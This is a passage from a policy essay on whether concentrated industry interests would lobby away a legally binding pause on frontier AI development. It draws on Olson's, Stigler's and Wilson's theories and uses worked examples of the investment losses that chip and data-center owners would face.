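# Would industry lobbying wear down an AI pause? Concentrated interests and the public's stake in safety

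## What an AI pause is and why it might wear away

An AI pause is a legally binding halt or cap on developing AI systems above some level of capability or computing power, for a fixed or open-ended period. Campaigners, researchers and a few legislators have proposed various forms of pause, usually because they think companies may soon build systems that nobody can reliably control and that safety research needs time to catch up. A small number of companies and their investors would bear most of the burden, while everybody would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe. Political scientists have long suspected that rules like this weaken over time because the industry keeps lobbying after the public stops paying attention. Whether that would happen to an AI pause is a separate question from whether a pause is a good idea, and the answer is as useful to opponents of a pause as to supporters.

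### What a pause would forbid, and who would end it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. A single model can write software, analyse documents and hold a conversation. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few companies can afford this, and virtually all the leading ones are in the United States, according to the campaign group PauseAI (2024).

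The capability limit for a pause is hard to define because the most advanced models keep improving. PauseAI's proposal would halt training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Companies now sell models far more powerful than GPT-4, so a legislature that copied the wording today would ban training some models weaker than those already on the market.

A pause could also set its limit by computing power. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a treaty that would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of computation. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how capable an unfinished model will be. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and developers keep learning to get more capability from the same amount.

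A pause on large training runs would also let research continue, which may greatly weaken the pause's effect. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the training of its latest model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days if research and development continued, and thought this figure slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Such forecasts involve a lot of guesswork, but it is easy to believe that continued research shrinks the delay, since staff keep improving their methods while the large run waits. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research and development itself.

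Most of what people now do with AI would remain legal under these proposals. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, targets artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Its preamble includes a commitment to preserve access to the benefits of other AI systems. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposed an international body to monitor development and enforce the bans, but conceded that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

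Whether a pause should cover chip research is disputed. The researcher Nora Belrose warned that if it doesn't, the computing power a given sum buys could keep doubling every 2.5 years. After a ten-year pause, a sixteenfold gain would then be available at once. PauseAI, which quotes her in *Mitigating pause failures*, also supports pausing the relevant hardware improvements.

A pause also needs a way to end. It could end on a fixed date, though a legislature may extend it, or when some condition is met. PauseAI's condition is that people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control, and someone would have to judge when that was true. In the treaty that the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, described in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, AI safety institutes would determine when the risks had become unacceptable and a pause should start. A commenter on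 *Is pausing AI possible*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, wanted any argument for a pause to include its "resume" conditions, but doubted that alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) has a well-defined end point. The choice of judge affects how durable a pause is, because firms have most reason to lobby whoever can end it.

### Voluntary slowdowns and data center bans

Anthropic's six-week delay is not a pause in this sense, because no law requires it. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes a 14-day wait before the company uses its most advanced models to help build their successors, and no law requires that either. Anthropic can drop either measure whenever it likes. Both came after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026. The heads of some rival companies endorsed his call.

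In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing it down instead. Yet he also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. If enacted, this rule would come close to a conditional pause. Six days after the essay, he said that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He rated the chance of China joining as "very low", according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), but added that "we should try".

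Local bans on data centers, the buildings that house the chips, are binding, but they restrict construction rather than AI training. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, stopped state permits for new large data centers for up to a year, citing utility bills, water and the power grid. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) gives the cut-off as 50 megawatts of electricity demand. Under her order, companies can still train models of any size, and they can build data centers in other states. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) noted that the largest data centers had mostly gone elsewhere already. Maine came close to a similar moratorium earlier in the year, but its governor vetoed the measure because it would have blocked a proposed data center in a town that had lost its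 mill. The veto fits the erosion argument in that one project with a lot at stake outweighed a statewide measure, but it isn't an example of a rule being worn down, because the moratorium never took effect.

No government had a binding pause on frontier AI in force in early December 2026, and US political leaders had publicly opposed one. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its edge to China (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Two weeks later the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

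Congress had passed none of the bills before it. The most sweeping was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a permanent ban (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three others, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Blocking one model would not halt frontier development. The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three because it would let CAISI, a federal testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. If CAISI used that power, the limits would count as a cap and therefore as a pause. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

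### The erosion argument

Suppose a government did adopt a pause. The argument that industry would wear it down has five premises.

1. **A pause puts large costs on a few firms and investors.** They have bought chips and raised money in the expectation of selling ever more capable models. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 alone brought in $81 billion, by Ortutay's account. People with that much at stake have good reason to pay for lobbyists.

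2. **Its beneficiaries are many and poorly organized.** Each citizen gets the lower risk whether or not he or she does anything to defend the pause, so each does better by leaving the work to others. Economists call this a collective action problem.

3. **Public attention falls once the alarm passes.** People may go on telling pollsters that they support the pause while they stop voting or writing letters about it. Success makes this worse, because a pause that works produces no disasters and so no headlines.

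4. **Lobbying, capture and economic leverage turn persistence into looser rules, by repeal or by other means.** Capture is the drift of a regulator's decisions towards the industry it regulates, through that industry's influence. Economic leverage needs no lobbyist at all: a government that depends on AI investment for growth and tax revenue may loosen the rules for fear of losing it.

5. **The pause does not create defenders strong enough to offset this.** Some laws do. A public pension creates pensioners, who punish politicians for cutting it. A pause sends nobody a monthly payment.

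The conclusion is that the pause gives way before its purpose is met.

The first three premises establish only that one side will try harder for longer. Many industries have resented a rule for decades without getting rid of it, so the argument depends mostly on premise 4. It also needs premise 5 to rule out the possibility that the pause creates its own support over time.

Even if all five are true, they don't establish how fast a pause would erode, and the conclusion depends on that. Amodei thinks a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown. The best-known recent case of this kind is the Dodd-Frank banking law, which Congress eased in 2018, eight years after passing it. At that rate, a two-year pause would end before it had eroded much, while a fifteen-year pause would be at serious risk,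 so the argument is much stronger against long pauses than short ones.

### Erosion and justified relaxation

A pause is supposed to end at some point, so its ending alone doesn't show that it failed. *Justified relaxation* is loosening that follows from evidence, either because researchers have met the end condition or because some part of the rule turns out to add nothing to safety. *Erosion* is loosening that happens before the pause has served its purpose and succeeds because of pressure from the firms it restrains. It includes open rollback through a new law, generous exemptions, weak enforcement, and policy drift, in which the text stays the same while technology advances beyond what it covers. A pause can also end early for other reasons, such as a treaty partner cheating or a court striking down the law. That would be a failure, but not the one the five premises describe.

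Suppose the regulator raises the compute threshold tenfold in the third year of a pause. This is justified relaxation if published tests show that developers can control models of the new size. If there are no such tests, and the companies have spent the year asking for the change, it looks like erosion. Real cases will be less clear. Firms will lobby for looser rules whether or not the evidence supports them, and they will sometimes be right, so lobbying alone is weak evidence of erosion.

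Officials' stated reasons are also weak evidence of whether a pause eroded. A government could sincerely share Johnson's worry about China, and Lifland, who wants a pause, would resume development if China refused a deal and seemed determined to race. But the China argument also serves the companies' interests, and tech firms and their allies used it against data center moratoriums. The best available check is to compare what happened with conditions the government wrote down before the pause began. If it wrote none, people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about whether the pause eroded, and probably nobody will be able to settle the dispute.

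### The opposite fear

Some critics expect a pause to last too long. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI with no predictable end date and delay it by more than ten years. He was worried about a generic pause, demanded without a short, definite term. He argued that nobody can strictly prove an AI system is safe, so a pause that waits for proof would tend to be extended, with support from people who have other motives, such as protecting jobs. He pointed to Germany, where a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 contributed to a complete phase-out. He admitted that the record is mixed, since scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Some of his examples of lasting restrictions, such as the bans on human cloning, restrained no large existing industry, so they are weak evidence of what a rich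 one could do. Germany is harder to reconcile with the erosion argument, because the utilities there had reactors running and lost anyway. Although Barnett feared that a pause would last politically, he doubted that it could hold in practice without measures worse than the problem. He thought that holding one for decades might take something like a global police state, as training gets cheaper and every country gains more by defecting.

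### Where the premises could fail

The next section explains why a few firms can organize more easily than millions of citizens, which is the theory behind premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 would weaken if most AI investment kept its value during a pause, or if some leading firms stood to gain from it. The sections on data centers and on whether the industry would lobby as one cover these possibilities. The section on how organized the public's side really is tests premise 2, and the history of Dodd-Frank tests premise 3. Premise 4 needs four sections, because lobbying, capture, dependence on investment and weakening without repeal are separate routes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The section on a pause's own defenders covers premise 5.

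## Why a few firms can organize more easily than millions of citizens

Six firms that want a pause lifted may organize more easily than 130 million households that want it kept. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will usually do nothing for their common interest, even when they all agree on what it is. He was disputing an assumption then held in much of political science, that people who share an interest form a group and press for it.

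### Olson's condition

Olson starts from collective goods, which everyone in a group receives once anyone supplies them. A tax cut for an industry is a collective good for its firms. Keeping the pause would be one for households, and lifting it would be one for the AI companies.

Suppose the good is worth *V* to the group as a whole and costs *C* to obtain, and one member receives a fraction *F* of the total gain. That member will pay the entire cost alone if

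*F* × *V* > *C*

In Olson's version the money buys the good for certain. Lobbying only improves the odds, so the condition needs one more term, Δ*p*, for the change in the probability of winning:

*F* × *V* × Δ*p* > *C*

*F* is one sixth for each of six equal firms but one 130-millionth for each of 130 million equal households, so hardly any realistic *V* is large enough for a household to pass the test.

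Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member passes this test on its own. In an "intermediate" group nobody passes, but there are few enough members that each notices when another fails to contribute, so they may strike a bargain. In a "latent" group nobody notices, and nobody contributes without selective incentives, Olson's term for penalties on those who don't contribute and rewards only for those who do. Larger groups also take more effort to organize, because there are more members to find, persuade and bargain with.

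Small groups also tend to spend less on a shared goal than would be best for the group, because each member stops paying when its own share of the gain from spending more no longer covers its cost. The member with the most at stake tends to pay far more than its share while the others contribute little, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

His evidence for business lobbies was mostly counts. Excluding Indian tribes, a congressional index from the late 1940s listed 1,247 lobbying organizations, 825 of which represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. These counts fit the theory well, but they don't measure how often lobbies win.

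### An example with invented numbers

Suppose each of six firms would gain $10 billion if the government lifted a pause, and each of 130 million households would lose $1,000, including the dollar value it places on the extra risk. Either side can buy lobbying campaigns at $20 million each. A side's first campaign raises its chance of getting its way by one percentage point, and each later campaign adds half as much as the one before.

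For a single firm, the first campaign costs $20 million and is worth 1/6 × $60 billion × 0.01, or $100 million. The second is worth $50 million and the third $25 million. A fourth would be worth only $12.5 million, less than its cost, so the firm stops after spending $60 million. The other five firms can then spend nothing, since a fourth campaign isn't worth the money to any of them.

The first campaign is worth $10 to a single household (1/130,000,000 × $130 billion × 0.01), so no household will spend $20 million on it. Households won't make small donations either, because $20 pays for only a millionth of a campaign, and the resulting change in the odds is worth about a thousandth of a cent to the donor.

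| | Six firms | 130 million households |
|---|---|---|
| Stake per member | $10 billion | $1,000 |
| Total stake | $60 billion | $130 billion |
| Value of the first campaign to one member | $100 million | $10 |
| Spending that would be best for the group | $100 million | $140 million |
| Spending if each member considers only itself | $60 million | $0 |

So the side with more than twice as much at stake contributes nothing. But this result is fragile, because if 3 million households (a little over 2%) each gave $20 out of duty or anger, they would match the firms' contribution. For someone who cares about other households as much as their own, that $20 buys about $1,300 of benefit, spread across the country.

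Higher personal stakes do much less than altruism to make donating worthwhile. A selfish household would have to value the pause at $2 billion to justify a $20 donation. Olson acknowledged in a footnote that people might rationally contribute to a large group's cause if the benefit were infinite or incalculably large, thinking of utopian and religious movements. Some people who think AI could kill everyone may reason this way, but I suspect fear for themselves isn't their main motive, because on these numbers most of the reason to donate comes from concern for other people. Olson also thought his theory fitted economic groups better than ideological or charitable ones, so it is a better guide to how firms behave than to how committed safety campaigners do.

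### How politicians respond

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and are its main beneficiaries. Political parties supply it in exchange for votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. His favorite example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. He was sure that informed voters would have rejected the quota in a referendum, but each voter lost too little to make studying it worthwhile. A legislator who denies favors to ten large industries therefore faces determined opposition from all ten, and the voters he has protected barely notice.

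One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads feared competition from trucks mainly on short hauls, and farmers wanted to use heavy trucks. The limits were tighter in states where rail hauls were short and looser where farms had many trucks. Together with road quality, these factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler admitted that the results of a second test, on occupational licensing, were not robust.

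An AI pause would be an unusual case for this theory, because most of the industry would presumably not have asked for it. Stigler knew that governments sometimes impose burdens on an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he considered these exceptional. He wrote that the political system tends to carry out all of majorities' strong preferences and disregard their weaker ones. If that's right, a pause is fairly safe as long as most voters feel strongly about it, however many lobbyists the firms hire. It becomes vulnerable when voters' support turns mild, so the third premise, on fading attention, matters more than the difference in budgets.

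Later economists softened the theory. A critique in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, complained that Stigler "overclaims", and gave his line about industries acquiring regulation as the main example. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, had already explained in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) why neither side usually gets everything. When a politician sets a regulated price, each increase wins support from producers and loses support from consumers. The politician keeps raising the price until the next increase would lose as much support as it wins, which normally happens between the competitive price and the monopoly price.

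The same reasoning suggests that a government under pressure would partly loosen a pause before considering repeal. It would stop when the political damage from public anger began to outweigh the benefit of industry support, a point that would shift as public attention rose or fell. Peltzman has also pointed out that rules that do some good can still favor large firms. For example, small innovators struggle to afford drug-testing requirements, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Some AI companies might likewise see advantages in a pause, which would split the industry.

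Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, modeled one group that pays a tax and another that receives a subsidy, both of which can spend money on political pressure to improve their position. The most important factor is the deadweight cost, the part of the payers' loss that nobody receives. When it rises, the payers lobby harder because each dollar that reaches the recipients costs the payers more than a dollar, while the recipients lobby less because they have less to gain.

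In an AI pause, the firms would bear the losses, including profits from products that nobody gets to use, such as medicines that AI would have helped to discover. These losses probably grow as AI gets more useful, so under Becker's model, resistance to a pause would increase over time. But if unrestricted development carries a serious risk of catastrophe, the same model implies that lifting the pause is the wasteful policy, and that the people it endangers have the larger stake in stopping it. This is why Becker could hold that lobbying sometimes pushes governments to correct market failures. Free riding still makes it hard for a diffuse group to produce pressure, so the public could lose even if it had the better case.

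Ando's *Do interest groups compete?* used data on additions to the US endangered species list to test whether pressure from one interest group changes how much pressure another applies. It found no support for that idea, though groups did respond to their own costs and benefits. A study of one kind of regulatory decision is thin evidence for AI policy, but it is a reason to doubt that a surge in industry lobbying would automatically prompt the pause's defenders to lobby more.

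### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought economists were using one explanation for too many kinds of regulation. In the late 1970s he sent students to study government agencies and test capture theory, according to the website Contemporary Thinkers. The resulting book, *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), developed his alternative, which sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Except for the AI pause, the examples below come from Stanford course slides titled *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

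| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes, an AI pause) |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics (rivers and harbors projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Stigler's theory works best for client politics, where a small group gains and everybody else loses a little. A pause falls under entrepreneurial politics. Wilson chose that name because such a policy usually needs a skilled politician, official or activist to rouse the public, often after a scandal or disaster, and put the industry on the defensive.

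However, lifting a pause belongs in a different category from adopting one. It would be client politics, because the benefits would go to a few firms while the added risk would fall on everyone. A simple comparison of the two sides' strength seems to me to miss that the public could win the dramatic fight over adoption and then lose a series of dull ones over exemptions and thresholds.

A policy can also shift from one of the four types to another. A Princeton course chapter on them is meant to teach "how to change the politics you have into the politics you want". If voters came to believe that a pause was depriving them of better medicine or cheaper services, its costs would be diffuse as well, and the firms would have millions of potential allies. If a pause protected the jobs of an organized profession, its benefits would become more concentrated, and the firms would face opponents who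 could also afford lobbyists. Stigler's licensing data contain a small example of concentrated interests on both sides. Veterinarians were the only occupation in his sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and they obtained licensing later in states with a lot of livestock.

### Laws that passed anyway

Olson's theory, taken strictly, does not easily explain three laws Congress passed in the decade after he published it: a motor vehicle safety law in 1966, the Clean Air Act in 1970 and the Consumer Product Safety Act in 1972. All three imposed costs on organized industries to benefit a public that mostly belonged to no lobby. Congress substantially expanded the Clean Air Act in 1990, so at least one of these laws got stronger over its first twenty years.

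Stigler's theory does not easily explain what happened in the decade after his article. He had used airlines and trucking to show how regulators protect established firms from competition. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed in a new trunk airline since 1938. By 1980 Congress had opened both industries to new competitors, although many of the established companies objected. Concentrated interests can therefore lose, even on rules that have benefited them for decades.

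Olson thought business could lose political fights. He distinguished a single industry, which is a small group, from business as a whole, which is a large group with the usual free-rider problems. The National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still failed to stop measures it opposed, and some people regarded its support as a "kiss of death". Olson expected particular industries to have disproportionate power on questions that matter mainly to them, but not on broad national questions. An AI pause is both kinds of question, because a few firms would bear most of the direct cost, but the rule would be meant to prevent a catastrophe that could affect everyone. The firms would probably have the greatest advantage on technical details that nobody else is following.

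Diffuse interests sometimes win, partly because they have votes. The economist Richard Wagner, reviewing Olson's book, argued that politicians who want those votes will propose laws for consumers or farm laborers even if no organization asks for them. Olson agreed in an appendix he added in 1971, but maintained that organization still matters a good deal. Activists can play the same role. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked the car industry's safety record in a 1965 book and helped to bring about the 1966 law. Such entrepreneurs explain how laws pass better than how they last, because winning a new law brings much more fame than defending an old one.

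Patrons are another explanation. One rich donor or foundation that cares enough about the outcome can meet Olson's condition alone, which makes a latent group more like a privileged one. In the example above, a single gift of $60 million would match the firms. The political scientist Jack Walker found in the early 1980s that most American citizen groups had relied on outside money to get started. Their strength therefore depends on a few funders, who may lose interest or change their minds.

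Selective incentives can keep a large group going for longer. The American Medical Association helped its members defend themselves against malpractice suits and published journals they needed, so doctors paid their dues whether or not they cared about its lobbying. Olson called its political power a by-product. But trade associations also sell useful services, such as statistics and credit references on customers, so selective incentives don't obviously favor the public. A group campaigning for an AI pause also has less to offer that its members couldn't get elsewhere, apart from company and a sense of purpose.

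Gunnar Trumbull went further than these replies in *Strength in Numbers* (2012). He used cases from retail, consumer credit, pharmaceuticals and agriculture in several countries to argue that diffuse interests often win and that Olson's followers had misread the history. The hard part of influencing policy, in his view, is legitimacy: a group must persuade legislators that its aims serve the public better than its opponents' do. Diffuse interests gain legitimacy through what he calls legitimacy coalitions, in which activists, regulators and sometimes part of the industry unite around a story about the public good, such as protection from harm. An industry that lobbies alone looks self-interested and may fail despite its money.

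Supporters of an AI pause have a strong argument that it would protect people from harm, and some AI executives have endorsed a slowdown, so a coalition between them is conceivable. But the companies can counter that a pause would let China get ahead. Trumbull's cases show that diffuse interests can win, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a pause would be to survive, because nobody has a representative sample of such fights. The theory seems right that organizing is harder for the public, but wrong if it implies that the public is bound to lose.

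### An industry that grows while lawmakers learn

Olson's condition describes the two sides at one moment, but the AI industry is growing quickly. In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Callander (2025) describes regulating a new technology as a race. Policymakers learn about the technology's harms largely by watching people use it, and the industry grows in the meantime. By the time policymakers know which rules they want, the industry may be strong enough to block them.

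Callander argues that market value doesn't translate directly into political power. In his account, an industry's power depends on how many votes it can deliver, which is determined by four things: *numbers* (the votes within the industry and its value chain), *message* (how sympathetic the public is), *money*, and *coverage* (whether the votes lie in places where the electoral system makes them count). The cryptocurrency industry shows how far money alone can go. It used its enormous valuations to become the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle.

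The leading AI developers have money too. They employ far fewer people than the car industry does, but chip suppliers, data center builders and businesses that depend on AI could add votes in many more places. Callander offers an argument but no measurements, so it is hard to say how quickly this happens. He suggests two ways to slow it down. A legislature could give an independent agency authority over AI early, which would shield policy from some political pressure, although the industry might capture the agency. The legislature could also separate the richest parts of the industry from those with many jobs and a popular message, so that no single firm has all three sources of political power.

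A pause would not necessarily stop this growth, because companies could keep gaining customers and hiring staff while selling their existing AI products. An early pause would face a weaker lobby at first, but after five years of these sales it could face a much stronger one.

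## Data centers and other investments that a pause would devalue

How hard AI companies would fight a pause depends on what it would cost them. The investment figures in the news are a poor measure of that cost because they combine money that companies have spent on chips and buildings with money they have promised to spend and profits they hope to make. A pause would affect each differently.

### What a company stands to lose

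Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on chips that would earn $3 billion a year without a pause and $2 billion with one. The company should be willing to spend up to $1 billion a year to get the pause lifted. The $10 billion is a sunk cost, meaning that no later decision can recover it, and standard economic theory says that a sensible firm ignores sunk costs. The company would therefore have the same reason to lobby if it had received the chips as a gift. The price it paid matters only as a rough guide to what it expects to earn.

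The company could escape the loss if another buyer had an equally profitable use for the chips. Economists call an asset "specific" when it has no such use. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) argues that owners of specific assets are the most committed opponents of a policy that threatens them. Oil companies have put their capital into reserves, drilling technology and refineries, which have little value outside the oil business. If a company sells an oil field, the buyer then has the same reason to defend it. AI chips are specific in one sense, because they have few uses beyond AI and similar heavy computation, but a pause would still allow many uses of AI.

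Companies can sometimes get out of promises to spend, which makes these different from money already spent. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of spending by the end of September 2026, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion. About $69.8 billion of the total is due within a year and about half by the end of 2030, with the last payments due in 2045 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026).

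These commitments are not all equally binding. About $213.8 billion is in agreements that include a right to terminate or depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising the money to build. But Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, with some exceptions. If a legal ban on large training runs counted as one of those exceptions, much of the loss would move from Anthropic to its suppliers.

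Headline figures can greatly overstate how much a company is committed to spend. According to PitchBook (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice. The payments from December 2026 onward total $37.5 billion, but if Anthropic gave notice at the start of that month, it would owe only about $3.75 billion.

Commitments also affect who bears a loss more than how large it is. Google loses nothing if Anthropic has to pay for idle chips, but it has to find another customer if Anthropic can cancel. Adding Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers' investments therefore counts some data centers twice.

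Expected profits are probably the largest loss from a pause, and the hardest to measure. Share prices give some indication. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq composite, a stock index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion of market value, then regained part of it, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Many of those companies have little to do with AI, so the figure only roughly indicates how much wealth depends on guesses about future AI earnings. Shareholders could lose a lot of that wealth in a pause even if every chip stayed in use.

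### Lenders, utilities and towns

The largest cloud companies used to pay for data centers mostly from their own profits. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The companies have borrowed to cover the difference. The Bank of England expects the large cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

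Much of the risk has moved to other investors. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a separate company borrows money to build a data center and a cloud company promises to lease it for years. The debt stays mostly off the cloud company's books. Private credit funds and other institutional investors hold it, and banks provide the separate company with credit lines. Chips can be financed this way too. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by the investor website Augment before Anthropic's filing, describes a deal of roughly $36 billion in which a special-purpose company would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom would partly protect the lenders if the chips were worth less than expected. Augment could not confirm that the deal had closed, but if it did, a pause that lowered the value of AI chips could hurt people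 who don't develop AI models.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread. The Bank was not discussing a pause, but opponents of one could use the warning to argue that a pause would devalue these investments and start a financial crisis. That argument would be much more persuasive to the public than one about losses to their shareholders.

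Pension funds own shares in the same companies, and some invest in private credit. Utilities have planned power plants and transmission lines around the electricity they expect data centers to buy. Towns with data centers collect property taxes from them and may have budgeted for years of growth, though voters elsewhere have fought to keep data centers out.

Most of these outsiders don't care what the chips compute. A lender wants the lease payments, a utility wants its bills paid, and a town wants the building to stay on the tax roll. If the chips kept running existing models, these groups would lose little except the growth they had expected. So AI companies could recruit them as allies much more easily if a pause stopped construction than if it stopped only large training runs.

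Pension savers are a weaker ally for the AI industry than the size of their funds suggests. Each has a small stake in AI shares and, like the public in Olson's theory, little reason to organize. They would also benefit from the lower risk under a pause. Fund managers are few enough to organize, but they hold many other assets and can sell AI shares much faster than a cloud company can sell a data center.

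### An example of how the loss shrinks

Chips lose value quickly even without a pause. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the total stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s by January 2026, and the H100, which went on sale in 2022, by then brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. Sales of new H100s don't show how much owners can still earn from old ones, but owners can't count on decades of use.

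Suppose companies own $500 billion of new chips and write them off evenly over five years, so the chips lose $100 billion of value a year. Suppose also that a pause would remove 40% of their remaining value. If the pause started now, the owners would lose $200 billion. If it started in two years, when the chips were worth $300 billion, they would lose $120 billion. If it started in four years, they would lose $40 billion.

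That assumes nobody buys any more chips. The table also shows the loss if companies buy $100 billion or $200 billion of new chips at the end of each year and write those off over five years too.

| Owners' loss, in billions of dollars | Pause starts now | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips | 200 | 120 | 40 |
| $100 billion of new chips a year | 200 | 192 | 152 |
| $200 billion of new chips a year | 200 | 264 | 264 |

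If the owners make no new purchases, each year of delay saves them $40 billion. The lobbying campaigns in the previous section's example cost $20 million each, so one would pay for itself for the owners as a group if it had a 1-in-2,000 chance of delaying the pause by a year. A company can therefore benefit from lobbying that only delays a pause, such as asking for another study, a longer consultation or a later start date.

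The draft SAFE AI Act would give companies a grace period of 18 months before most of its measures took effect, which would reduce the loss on existing chips from $200 billion to $140 billion. But companies that buy more chips during a grace period may have more to lose at the end of it than at the start. A legislature could deal with this by announcing early that chips bought after a certain date will get no exemptions.

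The table also shows how much owners would gain from the repeal of a pause that began today and reduced the value of new chips by the same 40%. If nobody buys new chips, repeal is worth $120 billion to them after two years and $40 billion after four. In that case, a pause would face its most determined opponents before adoption and in its first year or two, and would be safer from repeal after that. If companies keep buying chips, however, their stake in repeal grows again. They would presumably buy fewer chips during a pause, or pay less for them, because they could do less with them. But even if they bought the chips cheaply, they would still gain from an end to the restrictions.

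Purchases have been growing, so the last row of the table is closer to reality than the first. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, and ignoring retired chips, about 60% of all capacity is less than a year old. That capacity accounts for a smaller share of the money spent, since newer chips provide more computing per dollar. Still, as long as this growth continues, most of the industry's chips will be nearly new, and a pause would be expensive whenever it began.

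A company's debts may outlast the chips it borrowed to buy. According to the BIS, most of the bonds that the big cloud companies issued in 2025 run for more than five years. A company could reach the fourth year of a pause with chips worth very little and still owe most of what it borrowed for them. The debt is also a sunk cost, because the company owes it whether or not the pause continues. But if the company might go bankrupt without the income from frontier models, its managers and lenders have a reason, which the table leaves out, to keep fighting the pause.

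### Chips that can run existing models

The main objection to these figures is that a pause on training would leave the chips free to run existing models, the source of Anthropic's $17 billion a quarter. Companies would also save the money they now spend on training new models. A pause might even raise profits for a while, so it is hard to be sure that 40% is right.

With a loss of 10% instead, the owners in the example would lose $50 billion if the pause started now, $30 billion if it started in two years and $10 billion in four. These losses are much smaller, but still large enough to justify a great deal of lobbying. The objection therefore seems right about the size of the loss on chips, but wrong if it concludes that owners would have no reason to oppose a pause.

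During a pause, a cloud company that rents out chips would need only enough customers, and existing models may attract them. A developer that signed contracts expecting better models would be in a harder position. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 average about $105 billion a year, while its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. It could close that gap with existing models if new customers kept arriving, and its revenue grew 47% in one quarter. But Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If nobody could release a better model, rivals with similar ones would compete mostly on price.

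How much value these investments would lose also depends on the design of the pause. A cap on the largest training runs would mostly affect the clusters that companies built for those runs, and owners could use the chips for smaller jobs. The broader pauses that Lifland and PauseAI favor are harder to get around, but they would leave more chips idle and give more companies a reason to oppose them.

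### Fossil fuels and German reactors

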